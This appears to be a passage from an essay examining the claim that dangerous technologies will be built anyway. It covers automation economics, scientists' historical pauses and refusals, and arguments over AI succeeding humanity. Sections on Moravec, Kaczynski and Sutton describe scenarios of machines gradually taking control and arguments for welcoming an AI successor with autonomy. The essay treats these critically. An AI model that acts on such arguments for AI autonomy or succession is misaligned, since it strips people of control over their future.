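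Barnett and colleagues' historical evidence is better at showing that a technology will arrive than at showing when. They cite Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, who independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and the British and German engineers who first ran jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Like Merton's multiples, these examples include only inventions that somebody made. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, became available around 2020, and that OpenAI trained it in 2022. The gap of about two years is short, but it measures how soon one company acted. To support the replacement premise, they would need to estimate how much later the next company would have trained such a model.

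They also point out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, currency and tax collectors. This is striking evidence of convergence, but civilisations can acquire the same things millennia apart. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than two thousand years before it did in Mesoamerica, and the Aztecs had neither iron tools nor carts.

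Even a few decades make a great difference to the workers whom machines displace. Suppose the workers in an occupation retire at an even rate over forty years. If machines also take forty years to replace them, employers could stop hiring and never dismiss anyone. If machines take ten years, only a quarter will have retired by then, and the rest will lose their jobs. Machines end up doing the work either way, but the slower change mostly harms young people who have to choose another career, while the faster one mostly harms people who already have mortgages and twenty years' experience.

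Barnett and colleagues concede that delay and regulation may be possible, but deny that people can permanently give up a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They mention British bans on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers evaded, and American controls on encryption, which collapsed within five years. They consider nuclear power a weak counterexample, because countries could burn coal and gas instead, and say that human cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage.

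These explanations are reasonable, but they make the rule hard to test. Whenever people have held back a technology, someone can say afterwards that it had a good substitute or would have brought benefits too slowly. The evidence from nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues consider the true test, is mixed. Several countries built them despite efforts to limit them, but only nine have them now, and others that could build them have not.

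Automation can help workers do their jobs or replace them. Barnett and colleagues compare a cleaner who has a better vacuum cleaner with a robot that cleans the room alone. They expect the robot to outcompete the cleaner, because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without any workers. This shows why a customer might want the robot if it were cheap and reliable, but it doesn't show that workers will be replaced in every occupation. A hospital could buy a program that reads scans by itself or one that points out suspicious areas to a radiologist. The hospital's choice will depend partly on who is liable for mistakes, which courts and legislators decide.

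### Why firms may automate too much

Barnett and colleagues warn that companies that don't anticipate full automation may struggle. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) describe how companies that automate could also leave each other worse off. Workers are also customers, so a firm's layoffs reduce spending on its rivals' products as well as its own. The firm keeps all the savings but bears only part of the lost sales.

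With their illustrative figures and a day's wages set at $100, a machine does the same work for $30, so the firm saves $70. The laid-off worker recovers 30% of his income from a new job or benefits, which leaves him $70 poorer. He used to spend half of his income on the industry's products, so the industry's sales fall by $35. If seven equal firms share those sales, the firm that laid him off loses only $5.

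The firm therefore gains $65 from automating the job, before the cost of fitting the machine into its operations. Suppose this cost rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $100 for the hardest. The firm will automate 65% of its jobs. If all seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35 in lost sales and automate only 35%.

| Firms in the industry | Jobs each firm automates | Gain in daily profit per original job | Daily tax per automated job that would bring the share down to 35% |
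|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6.13 | none |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4.59 | $17.50 |
| 7 | 65% | $1.63 | $30 |
| Very many | 70% | nothing | $35 |

With very many firms, each one replaces most of its staff but earns no more than before. With seven firms, workers' total income falls by about 46%, compared with about 25% if the firms had stopped at 35%.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that the firm's rivals lose. With seven firms, the tax would be $30 a day and would reduce the gain from automating a job from $65 to $35, so each firm would choose to stop automating at 35%. The government could spend the revenue on retraining. If laid-off workers then found better-paid jobs, automation would destroy less demand and the tax could fall.

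They find that the other remedies they consider would not solve this problem. A universal basic income would support people's living standards, but a firm would still gain as much as before from each layoff. A tax on profits takes the same proportion whatever the firm does, so the most profitable number of layoffs stays the same. Giving workers a share of profits would help a little. A voluntary agreement among four of the seven firms would reduce their automation to 50% if they kept to it, but each could earn more by cheating.

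In this model, a manager who says that the jobs would go anyway is wrong about his own staff. Each of the other firms automates 65% of its jobs whatever he does, so his restraint doesn't lead them to lay off more people. If he employs 1,000 people and automates only 35% of their jobs, he keeps 300 more of them in work. His firm loses $4,500 a day in profit, or $15 a day for each of those 300 jobs. So the claim in the competitive-loss form that restraint costs the firm money is true here, but the claim that it protects nobody is false.

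That changes if machines also produce more than the workers they replace. A firm that automates faster can then take customers from its rivals, and a firm that holds back may shrink and lay off the people it was trying to protect. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that this makes the excess automation worse. Every firm automates more to gain market share, but if they all do it, nobody's share grows. The $30 tax would then be too low.

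### How far the trap reaches

The size of the effect depends heavily on how much of their income laid-off workers spend in the industry that laid them off. Half is far too high for most single industries. Call-centre workers, for example, spend hardly anything on call-centre services. If they spent 2% of their income there, each lost job would reduce the industry's sales by only $1.40. A large number of firms deciding together would then have almost no self-interested reason to hold back, and would automate 68.6% of jobs instead of 70%.

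Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at one industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers spend less everywhere. They are right that the total loss could be large, but it would be spread across thousands of unrelated businesses. An agreement among call-centre firms would therefore do little for anyone's profits, and a tax would have to cover most of the economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a country acting alone could push automation abroad.

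Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also assume that firms are identical and make a single decision, and in the basic version of their model wages never change and owners spend nothing on the industry's products. They still find too much automation when they relax some of these assumptions. Falling wages can make machines less attractive, but in the extreme case this saves jobs only by pushing pay down almost to the cost of the machine. If laid-off workers move into better-paid work, however, firms automate too little, because each layoff increases demand and other firms get most of the benefit. The researchers think such moves are unlikely, because people who lost their jobs in the past usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

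Their measure of harm counts only wages and profits, so it also leaves out consumers' gains. In the basic version, machines make exactly as much as the workers did, so lower spending leads to lower prices. When seven firms go from automating 35% of jobs to 65%, then for each original job, workers lose $21 a day and owners lose $4.50, but customers pay $10.50 less for the same goods, which offsets about two-fifths of the loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that counting money in this way understates what people gain from more productive machines. The calculation would also leave out the medical cures that Barnett and colleagues hope for.

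Some automation brings only small gains, though. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who think the industry may favour "so-so" automation, which replaces workers without raising productivity much. An automated telephone menu may be an example, since it saves the company wages but wastes the caller's time. Customers gain least from this kind of automation, so it is the hardest to justify by its benefits.

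Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that machines that imitate people make workers replaceable and so weaken their bargaining power, while machines that let people do new things leave them with skills employers still need. He thought that researchers, businesses and governments had all encouraged imitation too much. If he is right, the seemingly inevitable replacement of workers results partly from research priorities and tax rules, which people can change.

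Drago (2025), co-founder of another start-up, Workshop Labs, makes a similar reply to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*. He rejects the idea that technology completely determines its own future. He thinks people can speed up some technologies relative to others, which is called "differential" technology development. Someone can agree with him and still expect capable AI to come soon.

Steering research toward tools that help workers has limits, because building one doesn't stop anybody else from building a substitute for the worker. It may still be worthwhile, since a tool that gives people five more years of useful work benefits them even if a substitute eventually arrives. But a tool can also help one worker while replacing others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention Devin, a coding program that is supposed to let one senior engineer do the work of a five-person team. It helps that engineer,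 but the other four keep their jobs only if customers want about five times as much software.

The evidence on employment up to early 2026 is mixed. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. His explanation is weak evidence, because an executive may prefer to credit new technology rather than admit he hired too many people. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a more systematic study, an August 2025 working paper by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, as an early sign that AI is disproportionately affecting entry-level workers. But they wrote in March 2026 that layoffs were not yet large or fast enough to make the effect they predict easy to detect. To detect it, they would look for falling profits in industries with many layoffs, since a technology that cuts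 costs normally raises profits.

### From lost jobs to lost control

Machines that take people's jobs might go on to replace humanity without anyone deciding that they should. Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described how this could happen in his book *Robot*, which Joy (2000) quotes at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Moravec wrote that when North and South America became connected, slightly more efficient northern mammals eliminated almost all of the southern marsupials in only a few thousand years. He argued that in a completely free market, companies run by robots would likewise compete for land, energy and materials until people could no longer afford to live.

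Moravec thought governments could prevent this for a while by taxing the robot companies and using the proceeds to support people "in high style." Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's tax is meant to slow automation, while Moravec's would let people live on its profits. His tax would work only as long as people wrote the laws and machines obeyed them, so it could compensate people for losing their jobs but hardly for losing control.

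According to Joy, Moravec expected robots to succeed humanity eventually. Moravec's earlier book, *Mind Children* (1988), presented intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, so he did not see this simply as a defeat. His forecast depends on something like the replacement premise, because anyone who holds back loses to a more efficient competitor. His acceptance of the result depends on the separate claim that the machines are our children. Competition alone doesn't make the result good, since the marsupials also lost to better competitors and nobody thinks that was good for them.

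Joy also discusses a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people in a bombing campaign against industrial society. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but found some merit in the passage's reasoning. Kaczynski suggested that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones, until society was too complicated for anyone to switch them off. If machines succeeded humanity this way, no single builder would be decisive. Each company could truthfully say that its own product had not taken control from anyone, just as none of Glover's bandits took enough beans to make anyone hungry.

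### People who welcome a successor

Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity would split over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than people. He called those in favour Cosmists and those against Terrans, and he feared that a war between them could kill billions. He counted himself a Cosmist, with some misgivings. The premise that someone else would build the machines anyway does little to support his position. A war over whether to build them would make sense only if the Terrans had some chance of preventing it. He sided with the builders mainly because he thought that creating godlike intelligence would be a magnificent achievement, and that reason would be just as good if nobody else were trying.

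Richard Sutton relies on both kinds of claim. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton argued at a 2023 event in Toronto that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy one day. In a later conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable: humanity has no single authority or shared view that could control what happens; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

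Sutton's first step is close to premise 3, that nothing anyone can do would change the outcome. The next two amount to a replacement premise without a date. The first step is hasty, because countries have sometimes agreed on narrower matters without ever having a single government or agreeing on how to run the world. The last step is also uncertain, because the most intelligent people do not generally govern the rest of us. A much larger gap in intelligence might have a different effect, but Sutton has to show that it would.

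Even if all four steps are right, they don't show that we should welcome the machines. Sutton supports that separately, by suggesting that we could regard them as our offspring and be proud of them. Parents expect their children to outlive them and make their own decisions, but they usually hope to influence their children's character, and they don't expect their children to drive them out of their homes. If the comparison is good, it gives builders a reason to take great care over what kind of successor they create, which would usually mean going more slowly.

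### Joy's call to stop

In 1998 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the large computer company Sun Microsystems, heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil argue that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had always thought intelligent machines were very distant, but he came to believe that computers might be powerful enough for them by 2030. He realised that he might be making tools for building "the technology that may replace our species", and said this made him very uncomfortable.

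He also worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered virus or a tiny machine might copy itself. Making one might not require a government's money or rare materials like uranium. Joy therefore called for relinquishment, by which he meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them.

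Joy thought an arms race over these technologies was perhaps the greatest risk, because it would be very hard to stop once it had begun. But in 2000 he saw no enemy like Nazi Germany. He wrote that "our habits, our desires, our economic system" and a competitive need to know were driving people. He thought they could change course if they agreed on what they wanted and allowed inspections. He admitted inspections would be difficult, because companies would be developing the same technologies for commercial purposes and would want to protect their secrets.

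His own work was on making software more reliable. He said that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe this work would not make the world safer and better, and that he could now imagine that day coming. He made no exception for cases where someone else would continue the work. So besides hoping to make premise 3 false, he seems to have rejected premise 4, that an act is permissible if it leaves the outcome no worse.

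Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears, but in his reply, *Promise and Peril* (2000), he objected to giving up technological progress. He made the competitive-loss argument that doing so would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He also made a worse-builder argument, that a broad ban would drive research underground and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on dangerous skills. But he accepted narrow bans, for example on building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment.

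Kurzweil probably exaggerated what people could do in secret. He wrote that underground development would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", but secret laboratories would still lack the money, equipment and staff of a large industry. These shortages would hinder work on a machine that needs an enormous data centre more than work on a virus that a small laboratory could make. A stronger argument for the narrow bans Kurzweil preferred is that they restrict honest researchers less, so more researchers would comply.

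In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More argued that six billion people would never all agree to give up dangerous technologies, and that partial restraint would disarm responsible people while reckless developers ignored it. He concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster so that they could defend themselves. But he also said that "mere survival" was not enough for him. He valued knowledge and the effort to overcome human limits, so he thought relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved humanity's chances of surviving. This second argument would apply even if no one else were building the technologies. He hoped, though, that people would use the new technology to extend themselves instead of being left behind by it.

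In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, questioned whether these technologies were inevitable. They recalled that people in the 1950s had expected a small nuclear reactor in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and accidents greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had also seemed unstoppable until consumers began to boycott them. Brown and Duguid thought warnings like Joy's could help prevent the outcomes they predicted, because people respond to such warnings.

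Barnett and colleagues would answer that nuclear power had substitutes. Brown and Duguid's example is still good evidence against the idea that a technology advances as soon as it becomes possible, but they were too relaxed about AI. They wrote that computer scientists were about as far as ever from giving a machine the language and common sense of a five-year-old. AI has since come much closer, particularly in language. Social resistance can slow a technology, but people who think it is decades away may not start resisting in time.

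### Whether succession would be worth hastening

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that nobody could judge in advance which technologies to give up. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* reports his point that we still can't say whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. His argument doesn't depend on whether a rival would build the technology, and it counts equally against people who are confident that a machine successor would be good. If we can't evaluate cars after a century of use, we should be cautious about handing over the future to something nobody has seen. People who lost control to machines might also be unable to take it back, whereas a society can still restrict cars.

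More's best argument for speed is that people die while research continues. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction" of humanity. About 60 million people die each year, so an AI that brought a cure for every cause of death one year sooner could save up to 60 million lives. But with eight billion people alive, raising the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would kill 80 million people on average. On this count, getting the cure a year sooner is worthwhile only if it raises the risk by less than three-quarters of a percentage point. Counting future generations would make the acceptable increase far smaller, unless the lives of the machines that replaced us were worth as much as ours.

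People have long disagreed about whether machines could be conscious. In the conversation that first alarmed Bill Joy, the philosopher John Searle told Ray Kurzweil that robots could not be. If Searle was right, machines might fill the galaxy with inventions that nobody would be there to enjoy. Conscious machines could still have a great deal of happiness in a future without people, though the people who lost their own future might reasonably object that they had not agreed to it.

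A builder who believes that succession by machines would be good still has to answer that objection, and the existence of rivals doesn't answer it. If he believes this, he should want to bring succession about even if nobody else would. If he says he is building the machine only because others will, he is treating it as a harm he can't prevent, and he should welcome any agreement that could stop all of them from building it.

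## When scientists have refused or agreed to stop

A builder who would welcome an agreement may still doubt that one is possible. This doubt is part of premise 3, the claim that nothing he can do, alone or with others, would change what gets built. Scientists have tested this claim several times by refusing to help with something dangerous or by agreeing among themselves not to pursue it.

### Wiener's refusal

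Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. During the Second World War he wrote a paper for a government research committee. After the war, a researcher developing guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy. Wiener (1947) published his refusal as *A Scientist Rebels*. He wrote that such missiles could only "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately", and that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of militarists.

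Wiener knew that his refusal to share the paper would not stop the missile. The government owned the paper and could supply it, so he called his refusal a protest "pro forma". But he was glad the paper was hard to get, because this gave him a chance to raise the moral question with other scientists. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in a Trotskyist newspaper, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility". That criticism is fair if Wiener was trying to stop the missile, but he mainly wanted to keep out of the work and make other people think about it.

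Wiener found automation harder, because he accepted almost all the factual claims in the replacement argument. In a 1947 passage from *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), he wrote that scientists could not suppress the new techniques, and that trying to would only leave the subject to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers".

In 1949 Norbert Wiener refused to advise a large industrial corporation on automatic control and wrote instead to Walter Reuther, the president of the car workers' union. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949), he predicted factories without employees and an unemployment crisis within ten to twenty years, or within two if a war forced the pace. He admitted that other people would soon offer industry the same ideas, so he offered to help the union build the machines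 itself and keep the profits for workers or, if it preferred, to help it suppress the ideas altogether.

Wiener thought that if the union ignored him, he would probably have to take his ideas to a company with a decent labour policy, since otherwise they would go to people less friendly to workers. This is the worse-builder form of the argument. Wiener saw that its main difficulty was finding such a company, because he knew of none that was both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep the results in its own hands.

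The unions never took up the planning Wiener wanted. According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, which began in the 1960s, and 160,000 of them belonged to Reuther's union. In the long run, automation does not seem to have raised unemployment nearly as much as Wiener feared. He was right about premise 1, but his failure is weak evidence for premise 3. He was one professor writing to union officials who he thought had no training in such questions, and he never had an agreement among engineers whose effect could be tested.

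### The fission secret

In 1939 physicists came much closer to an agreement. They had just learned that uranium atoms could split, but did not yet know whether each split released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, who already feared a German bomb, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep the answer secret.

On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, promising a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot. He said he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

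Fermi and the French both overestimated the competition, each believing that "someone else" meant physicists everywhere. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment, which needed ingenuity, a powerful radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions.

Physicists had not yet published the number of neutrons released in each split, which mattered more than the fact that any were released. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority of his colleagues, so Columbia asked the journal to delay its papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider scheme. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent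 British physicists promised support, a laboratory in Washington agreed to withhold its results, and Niels Bohr accepted the plan although he doubted a bomb was feasible.

Joliot's group answered in early April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported that the Washington laboratory had seen neutrons. Szilard replied that those neutrons were a harmless by-product. Joliot decided to publish anyway, and on 22 April his group's estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5) appeared in *Nature*. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and the news may have prompted Soviet physicists to do the same.

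Joliot believed in open science and did not expect a bomb for many years, if ever. He and his colleagues wanted credit for the discovery, which would help them raise money for nuclear power. They also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep such an unusual promise, especially when the only people they knew to be behind it were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics department. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the promise more plausible. If so, premise 3 was false in February and seemed true in April mainly because of who had made the request. Still, an agreement might not have kept the secret for long, since fission had been discovered in Berlin and German physicists could have counted the neutrons themselves.

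A second attempt to keep fission research secret succeeded in 1940. Szilard withheld a paper of his own on nuclear reactors. He also asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep the result secret. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong and relied on heavy water instead, which they never had enough of. In June, two physicists at Berkeley published a step towards making plutonium without realising that it had anything to do with bombs. After an outcry, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin got the editors of American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. He promised the writers that their papers would eventually be published, with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within weeks,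 his committee of physicists controlled what Americans published about fission, without any government involvement.

Scientists can therefore keep an agreement without being forced to, at least for a time. But these scientists had agreed only to keep information from an enemy, and many of them soon helped their own side build the bomb.

### Pausing a line of research

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to put DNA from a monkey virus possibly linked to cancer into a common gut bacterium. The biologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan and urged him to stop, because the altered bacteria might infect people in the laboratory and spread. Berg postponed the experiment and became a leading advocate of a wider pause in research on recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms.

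In mid-1974 a large group of American molecular biologists agreed to suspend some recombinant DNA experiments. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 experts met at Asilomar in California and worked out conditions for resuming the research. Thomas Douglas writes in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014) that scientists widely respected the resulting guidelines. One exception came in 1977, when a San Francisco group racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the American rules had not yet approved, and had to destroy the results and start again.

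In 1974, biologists asked each other to pause some recombinant DNA experiments. Many laboratories could have done these experiments cheaply, and the technique later earned drug companies enormous sums. It would have seemed very plausible at the time that if one laboratory held back, another would go ahead. But the pause was meant to last only a few months, other experiments could continue, and the biologists all expected to resume the paused work.

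Thomas Douglas uses a more recent pause to answer scientists who say that someone else will soon produce the same knowledge. Two research groups had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and so perhaps between people. In January 2012 the leaders of both groups and other scientists agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Any of them could have resumed at any time. Douglas argues that a delay of months or years may be long enough to develop new rules or defences.

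No single member could have achieved this delay without the others. Before the agreement, a scientist who held back could expect another to carry on. But once everybody had stopped, any one of them could end the pause by starting again, so each was pivotal, unlike the traders in the unlimited Amsterdam market.

### Cloned and gene-edited children

People began to argue about human cloning long before anybody could do it. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of debates over the new biology, reports that Leon Kass of the US National Academy of Sciences called in 1971 for political control of research, with cloning among his examples. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Many countries then banned the cloning of human babies, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning.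 A company linked to a religious movement claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof, and nobody has yet shown that a cloned child exists.

No one is known to have cloned a human, partly because cloning is difficult and dangerous. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few women would agree to carry pregnancies with such odds. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so the technical barrier has fallen, but there is still little reason to clone a person. Infertile couples have other ways to have children, armies have no use for cloned babies, and a scientist who wanted fame would have to identify the child and so admit to what is a crime in many places.

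Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, is much easier. The editing tool CRISPR is cheap and thousands of laboratories use it, though making a baby also requires a fertility clinic. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the method was safe enough and society broadly agreed.

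In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. He had told several foreign scientists about his plans. Some advised him against it, but none made the plans public. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

The 2015 statement therefore failed to prevent the first case. More surprisingly, other scientists did not rush to follow He Jiankui. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but no birth is known to have resulted. He Jiankui had apparently expected admiration, and after his disgrace nobody else could expect it. This restraint may not last, because a clinic that wanted money rather than fame could keep its work secret, and American start-ups were raising funds in 2025 to research embryo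 editing.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. As *Biological risk from the mirror world* explains, all life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids (the parts of proteins) and right-handed nucleotides (the parts of DNA). A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade immune defences and cause disease in people, animals and plants. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises their concerns.

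Some of the people who gave the warning had been working towards mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her project. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist at Yale and another co-author, told the American immunologists' association (AAI, 2025) that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed".

By the autumn of 2025 there were several partial commitments on mirror life but no binding agreement. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders will not pay for attempts to create it, whereas Britain's main public funder, UKRI, only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. According to ECOticias, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists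 and funders, and said regulating the technologies that lead to mirror bacteria would need more discussion. NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, suggests that funders require a risk assessment with every proposal.

Nobody has made a mirror organism that can reproduce, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (April 2026). But the WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. In March 2026, according to Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make them was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the parts, including enzymes.

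Scientists can promise fairly easily not to make mirror bacteria, because nobody can make them yet and they would endanger their maker as much as anyone else. Scientists also give up little money, since the likely profits are in mirror molecules, which are harmless by themselves and may make longer-lasting drugs. But research on those molecules also supplies parts for a mirror cell, so the number of laboratories able to make one will grow even if everybody keeps the promise.

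### Why some agreements held

| Case | Who could do it | Cost | Could others see a breach? | Profit or military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missiles, 1947 | Several governments and their contractors | Very high | Rarely | Great military value | Work continued |
| Counting fission neutrons, 1939 | Two groups | Moderate | Yes, but only after publication | Credit, nuclear power, perhaps a weapon | Secrecy failed within weeks |
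| American fission papers, 1940 | A few groups | Moderate | Yes, editors saw the papers | Great military value | Secrecy held, and the United States built the bomb |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Many laboratories | Low | Usually, on publication | Very large profits later | A pause of some months, then rules |
| Cloned babies, since 1997 | Few groups | High, with many failed pregnancies | Only if someone revealed the birth | Little | No confirmed birth |
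| Gene-edited babies, since 2015 | Many laboratories, with a clinic's help | Fairly low | Only if someone revealed the birth | Possibly large profits | Three known children, few open imitators |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Nobody yet | Very high | Uncertain | Little for the organism, more for its parts | None exists |

A few teams should be able to agree more easily than many. Suppose each laboratory able to do something forbidden has a 1% chance of doing it in any year, independently of the others. With five laboratories, there is about a 60% chance that none of them does it within ten years. With fifty, the chance is under 1%. But if laws and funders cut each laboratory's yearly chance to 0.1%, the chance that none of the fifty does it within ten years rises to about 60%.

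The cases suggest that scientists' willingness to stop mattered more than how many groups had to agree. Two groups failed to agree in 1939, while many laboratories kept to the pause in 1974. Berg and his colleagues were well known in their field and asked for a brief, limited pause. Szilard's request had no end date and came from people the French hardly knew. In 1940 Breit protected scientists' claims to their discoveries, so they lost less by waiting, and editors could hold back papers from anyone who forgot or disagreed.

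"Someone else will" stayed true where a government wanted the result for war, or where one determined person could act before anyone with authority found out, as He Jiankui did. The harm from such a breach varies enormously. He Jiankui put three children at risk, and other scientists could condemn him and go on holding back. With mirror bacteria, a single breach might cause a worldwide disaster even if nearly everyone else kept the agreement.

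The cases are too few, and differ in too many ways, to separate these causes. The record may also overstate how well scientists have held back, because a clinic that had secretly cloned or edited a child would not appear in it.

### Unprofitable, or only delayed

Sceptics can reply, much as Barnett and colleagues did, that people gave up only what they did not much want. This is probably true of cloning. Recombinant DNA is a better example against the sceptics, because scientists paused the research even though it was valuable, but the pause lasted less than a year. In these cases, scientists acting alone never permanently gave up anything very profitable or decisive in war.

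This seriously limits how far the lesson applies to AI. Advanced AI may endanger its makers, as mirror bacteria would, but companies already earn billions from it. Its builders would have to give up far more than the biologists did, so they would probably need penalties or compensation, as well as a shared fear, to stop.

The sceptics' other reply, that a pause only delays the technology, is weaker, because a delay can itself do good. The biologists of 1974 used theirs to work out safer procedures. The delay in human cloning has lasted almost thirty years, and the children whom scientists might have harmed with the methods of 1997 were never born, which will remain true even if somebody clones a person in 2050. Delay does much less good if the danger stays the same and nobody prepares for it, though even then people have the years before the disaster.

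### A duty to hold back

Many scientists have held that they are responsible only for making discoveries, and that engineers and politicians are responsible for how people use them. Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, argues instead that scientists sometimes have a duty to leave a dangerous question alone, or at least not to spread what they learn. He thinks that each scientist must accept this duty personally, but that funders could require training in it and that courts could hold scientists liable for reckless work.

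Koepsell calls it the "eventual fallacy" to argue that someone will discover everything sooner or later, so one may as well do the research now. That argument would justify any research. He proposes a rough test instead. Research is justified only if L + P is greater than R, where L is the likelihood that others will independently make and use the discovery, P is the potential benefit of investigating now, such as a defence, and R is the risk of the research.

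He tries this on ice-nine, a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes all the water it touches. He sets R at 100, L at 99 and P at 0, because there is no cure. L and P add up to 99, which is less than R, so scientists should leave it alone. For smallpox he sets R at 90, L at 70 and P at 10, and the sum of L and P is again less than R.

The test does not fully exclude the fallacy. Koepsell himself says that L for ice-nine rises to 100 over a long enough time. If the research then offered a benefit of just 1, the sum would be 101, and the test would permit work that could end all life. This happens because L counts in favour of the research even when the research would not stop anyone else. It would be better to count only the part of L that the research would prevent. For ice-nine that part is zero, so the sum stays near zero however certain it is that a rival will make it.

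Koepsell's discussion of smallpox is more persuasive. After doctors eradicated the disease, the United States and the Soviet Union kept samples of the virus. Scientists now defend research on the virus partly by warning that someone else, in this case terrorists, might obtain it, but that danger exists largely because the two countries kept the samples.

Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, reaches a similar conclusion from the duties everyone has. People are responsible for some harms they never intended. Someone who knowingly creates an unreasonable risk is reckless, and someone who creates one they should have noticed but didn't is negligent. If I burn the brush off my field in a dry summer and the fire spreads, I am to blame whether or not I noticed the risk.

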